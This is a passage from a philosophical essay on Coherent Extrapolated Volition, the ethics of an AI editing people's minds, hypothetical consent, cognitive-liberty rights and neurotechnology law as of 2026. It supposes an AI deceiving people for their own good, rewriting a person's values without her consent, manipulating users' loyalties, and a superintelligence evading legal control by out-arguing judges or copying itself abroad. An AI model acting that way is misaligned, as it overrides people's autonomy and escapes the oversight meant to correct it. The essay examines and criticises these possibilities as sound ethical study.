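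These rules about influence would protect people from many drastic changes. But two days after writing them, he decided they might not belong in the first version of the process, because they could make it too hard for humanity to improve on the programmers' design. The first version was meant only to find out what humanity wanted next, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

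#### Choosing policies and editing people

An AI can use an extrapolation to choose policies by working out what wiser people would want, or to edit people until they match their wiser selves. A town council may reasonably build a concert hall because it thinks the residents would love music if they knew it better, but that doesn't justify putting something in the water to give them the tastes of music critics.

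Yudkowsky mainly had policies in mind. He suggested, for example, that humanity might use the result to set a few background rules that everyone could understand, rather than to control the details of individual lives. He thought that the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because people needed to invent their own philosophies. He would not have to change his mind if he disagreed with what the AI did.

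But his proposal does not rule out editing. He listed uploading everyone "whether they like it or not" among the things that would shock people today but that a future humanity might accept. He also refused to assume that people should never affect one another without consent.

Imagine a village organist called Marta who loves her church, her choir and her husband. The AI predicts that if she knew far more and thought far faster, she would lose her faith, find the music childish and her husband dull, and want to spend eternity on mathematics. That prediction gives the AI a reason to keep a good mathematics library open to her, and she loses nothing if she never visits it. She could also ask what the AI predicted and then decide for herself whether to study mathematics.

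Editing Marta into the mathematician would be much harder to justify. The mathematician would be glad of the change, but only because it had made her a mathematician. She might also be a poor judge of what Marta lost. Lewis's theory requires perfect acquaintance with what one is judging, and someone who can no longer be moved by a hymn is not perfectly acquainted with hymns. The AI would have to imagine a Marta who understands mathematics and can still love the choir as fully as she does now, and that Marta might want to keep both. Wilson warns that extrapolation may destroy something the original person valued, and this warning applies to the AI's prediction as well as to the edit.

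Peter Railton's version of the dispositional theory avoids part of this difficulty. He asks what your fully informed self would want your actual self to want, not what it would want for itself. An expert violinist would not want her younger self to attempt a concerto in her first lesson. The mathematician might similarly advise Marta, given who she is, to keep playing the organ.

Suppose even this adviser would tell Marta to abandon everything she loves. The advice might be correct, for instance if her whole life rested on a lie, but it would be a reason to tell her about the lie, not to change her without telling her. Yudkowsky accepted this for humans. He thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should drop the matter, because people are bad at predicting each other's deeper wishes and too fond of running each other's lives. Yudkowsky thought different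 precautions would apply to a superintelligence, which might have neither fault. But Fred may also have a right to govern his own mind, and if he does, a friend who predicts his wishes more accurately has no better claim to overrule him.

#### No single answer

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to think of humanity as having a hidden goal that an AI must help it discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It aims to help many people and organisations pursue different goals.

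*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) had already argued that extrapolated volition doesn't require everyone to agree about everything, since people can have different preferences without coming into conflict, and that any practical analysis has to consider the physical resources available to the AI. Two families who want the same lake are in conflict only if there isn't a lake for each of them. More resources would help less with preferences about how other people live. A man who wants nobody anywhere to commit blasphemy would still object to other people's blasphemy if he had his own planet.

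Yudkowsky argued that even enemies might agree to use extrapolated volition. He imagined unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers who fear that their own mistakes will ruin the future of Islam. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist who was building a superintelligence. They cannot expect him to follow the Koran, so they advise him to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world. They then realise that they should do the same.

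This is a good argument for not building one's own opinions into an AI. But the terrorists accept the procedure because they expect everyone to end up Muslim, and the atheist accepts it because he expects a different outcome. At least one of them will be disappointed by the result and may then withdraw their support.

The result might also be bad. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. One reader, Christian Rovner, wanted some rights that no majority could override. Yudkowsky answered that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted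 outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but could not adjust anything.

The Last Judge would have a nearly impossible job. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been as horrified by interracial marriage as by any real wrong, so the judge's horror would not be a reliable sign that something had gone wrong. But it would be no safer for the judge to approve everything. Yudkowsky imagined the judge seeing weeping parents whose infants the AI had taken away, along with a sage philosophical justification for taking them.

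*Position* (2026) recommends treating accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as fixed constraints that even humanity's extrapolated wishes cannot override, because almost any set of goals depends on them. It points out that an AI following extrapolated volition would deceive people for their own good if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. Honesty would protect Marta against secret persuasion, but an AI could honestly announce that it was about to edit her, so she would also need a rule requiring her permission. Yudkowsky would reply that whoever wrote that rule might have got it wrong. He might be right, but wrongly leaving Marta alone usually does much less harm than wrongly rewriting her, and it can be reversed.

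#### Dependence on the procedure

Suppose one programmer thinks studying physics would make Fred wiser, and another thinks studying scripture would. Each could run an extrapolation that ends with a Fred who approves of his own education. The AI can't choose between these two Freds by picking the wiser one, because they disagree about what wisdom is.

Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. Wisdom cannot be defined as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser, so he started from knowing more and thinking faster, which seemed less open to dispute, and let the process refine its definitions in stages. He allowed that different starting points might still lead to different, equally stable endpoints, but this did not trouble him much as long as each was a good place to live. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as combining all the states in which humanity might stop finding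 conflicts among its principles and judgements, and acting on whatever has the most coherent support across those states.

Acting on the wishes that different extrapolations share is a reasonable way to choose policies. If one extrapolation turns Marta into a mathematician, another into a nun and a third into a better organist, all three may want her to have good health, access to books and protection from violence. An AI could act on these wishes without deciding which Marta is the real one. But it would have no basis for editing her into any of them, since the other two would object.

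The procedure could also harm the people it creates. A sufficiently detailed simulation of Marta's future might be conscious. The AI would then be creating people in order to predict Marta, and perhaps deleting them afterwards. Yudkowsky wanted to forbid conscious simulations but worried that this might bias the predictions.

#### Hypothetical consent

Neither the Lady 3rd's prediction that humans would accept her offer nor a prediction that Marta's wiser self would agree to an edit counts as consent from the people affected. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a famous version of this objection when he argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

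Hypothetical consent carries more weight when nobody can ask the person for actual consent. Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims because they have good reason to think the victims would agree. The insane citizen in *Diaspora* may be in a similar position, and infants are too. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that extrapolated each infant's volition separately might find no wish to grow into an ordinary adult, because that plan is in the parents and the genes, not in a six-month-old's mind. He used this as an argument for extrapolating the volition of humanity as a whole.

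Yudkowsky's best reply to the objection is that he was not claiming to have anyone's consent. Whoever builds the first superintelligence will affect everybody and cannot get the agreement of billions of people beforehand. The builder can rely on their own values or try to find out what humanity would want, and he considered the second less arrogant. He also expected people's actual votes to take over gradually as they became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

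This reply works for rules that have to apply to everyone at once, but not for editing Marta, who is competent and can be asked. An extrapolation could help an AI decide what to offer her, but she would still have to decide whether to accept it. Yudkowsky would probably have wanted the same for himself. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf.

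### Rights over one's own mind

If the decision must be Marta's, the obvious way to protect her is to give her a right to make it. Writers have proposed several such rights, which overlap but leave different things unprotected.

Wrye Sententia, who directed the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in California, regards cognitive liberty as freedom of thought updated for an age of drugs and brain devices. In her view, people may use these to change their own minds as long as they do not harm others, and nobody may force them to. In 2003 her centre supported Charles Sell, a dentist whom the United States government wanted to medicate against his will so that he could stand trial for fraud. The Supreme Court allowed such treatment only under strict conditions.

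Anders Sandberg defends a broader right, morphological freedom, in an essay reprinted in More and Vita-More (2013), *The Transhumanist Reader*. He starts from the rights to life and to the pursuit of happiness. He argues that both require freedom to act, and that people cannot act freely if others control their bodies. A person's happiness may also require changing their body, so he concludes that the right to one's body includes the right to modify it. Because thinking depends on the brain, he extends this right to changes in brain structure.

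Sandberg's right is a negative one. If a man wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to help him either. The right also protects people who want to stay as they are. Sandberg hopes that people who want to change and people who don't will defend each other, since anyone who wants the freedom to change has a reason to oppose compulsory change. The Transhumanist Declaration, which More and Vita-More also reprint, includes both the freedom to change oneself and the freedom not to.

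He leaves aside some difficult cases, including mental illness and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. He writes that every ethical theory has "messy borderlands", which do not refute its central principle. Leaving these cases aside is fair in an essay about modifying bodies, but a loyalty implant changes the motivational system, so his argument does not establish when someone's agreement to one should count.

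In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue that the law protects bodies much better than minds. They propose a human right to mental self-determination, which criminal law would help to enforce. In *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno propose four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They hold that an intrusion violates mental integrity if it directly manipulates neural signals, lacks informed consent and causes physical or psychological harm. The right to psychological continuity would protect people's identity from changes that others make without their consent.

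Because the right requires harm, it would not protect Lucien when his housemate used electrodes to cheer him up, unless a court counted the intrusion itself as harm. It also requires direct manipulation, so it would not cover a speech, even one that listeners could not resist. Bublitz and Merkel's wider right could cover some indirect influences, but courts would then have to reconcile it with freedom of speech and decide when persuasion becomes too effective to be lawful.

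### The law in 2026

Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution when it amended Article 19 in October 2021. Scientific and technological development must now respect people's physical and mental integrity, and the law must especially protect brain activity and information derived from it. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete the data it had collected from the former senator Guido Girardi. The case concerned the collection of brain data, so it did not establish how a court would treat someone who altered another person's brain.

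UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers devices that record or influence the nervous system, asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against using such devices on children except for treatment. UNESCO recommendations are not binding on governments.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, has since February 2025 prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions brain–computer interfaces and virtual reality as possible means of manipulation. A separate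 ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These bans could cover a chatbot that tricks lonely people into giving away their savings. They would be less useful against an AI that slowly made its users more loyal to a political party, because a court might not regard a new loyalty as significant harm. Like Koivuniemi and Otto's definition of mind control, the bans depend on behaviour, so they would not cover a change of values that never affected what someone did. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a state would be likely to develop a loyalty implant for one of those purposes.

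None of these laws could bind a superintelligence directly. The AI Act imposes duties on the people and companies that supply or use AI systems, and it relies on fines, inspectors and courts. It can therefore have some effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, while governments can still stop a company or demand changes, as Hibbard wanted. Afterwards, a system that could out-argue judges or copy itself abroad would obey the law only if its builders had designed it to, or if something equally capable enforced the law against it. Legal rights would then need a guardian, though they could give it a more precise definition of permission than *Creating Friendly AI* did.

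These laws protect human beings, so they might not cover an upload at all. Chile's courts would have to decide whether a running program has "brain activity". The AI Act might even classify an upload as an AI system to be regulated rather than a person to be protected. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the same rights to any mind with the moral status of a person, whatever it runs on. But an upload cannot go to court by itself if its owner can pause it or restore a copy saved before it decided to complain. It would need inspectors with access to the computer and a complete edit log that the owner could not erase.
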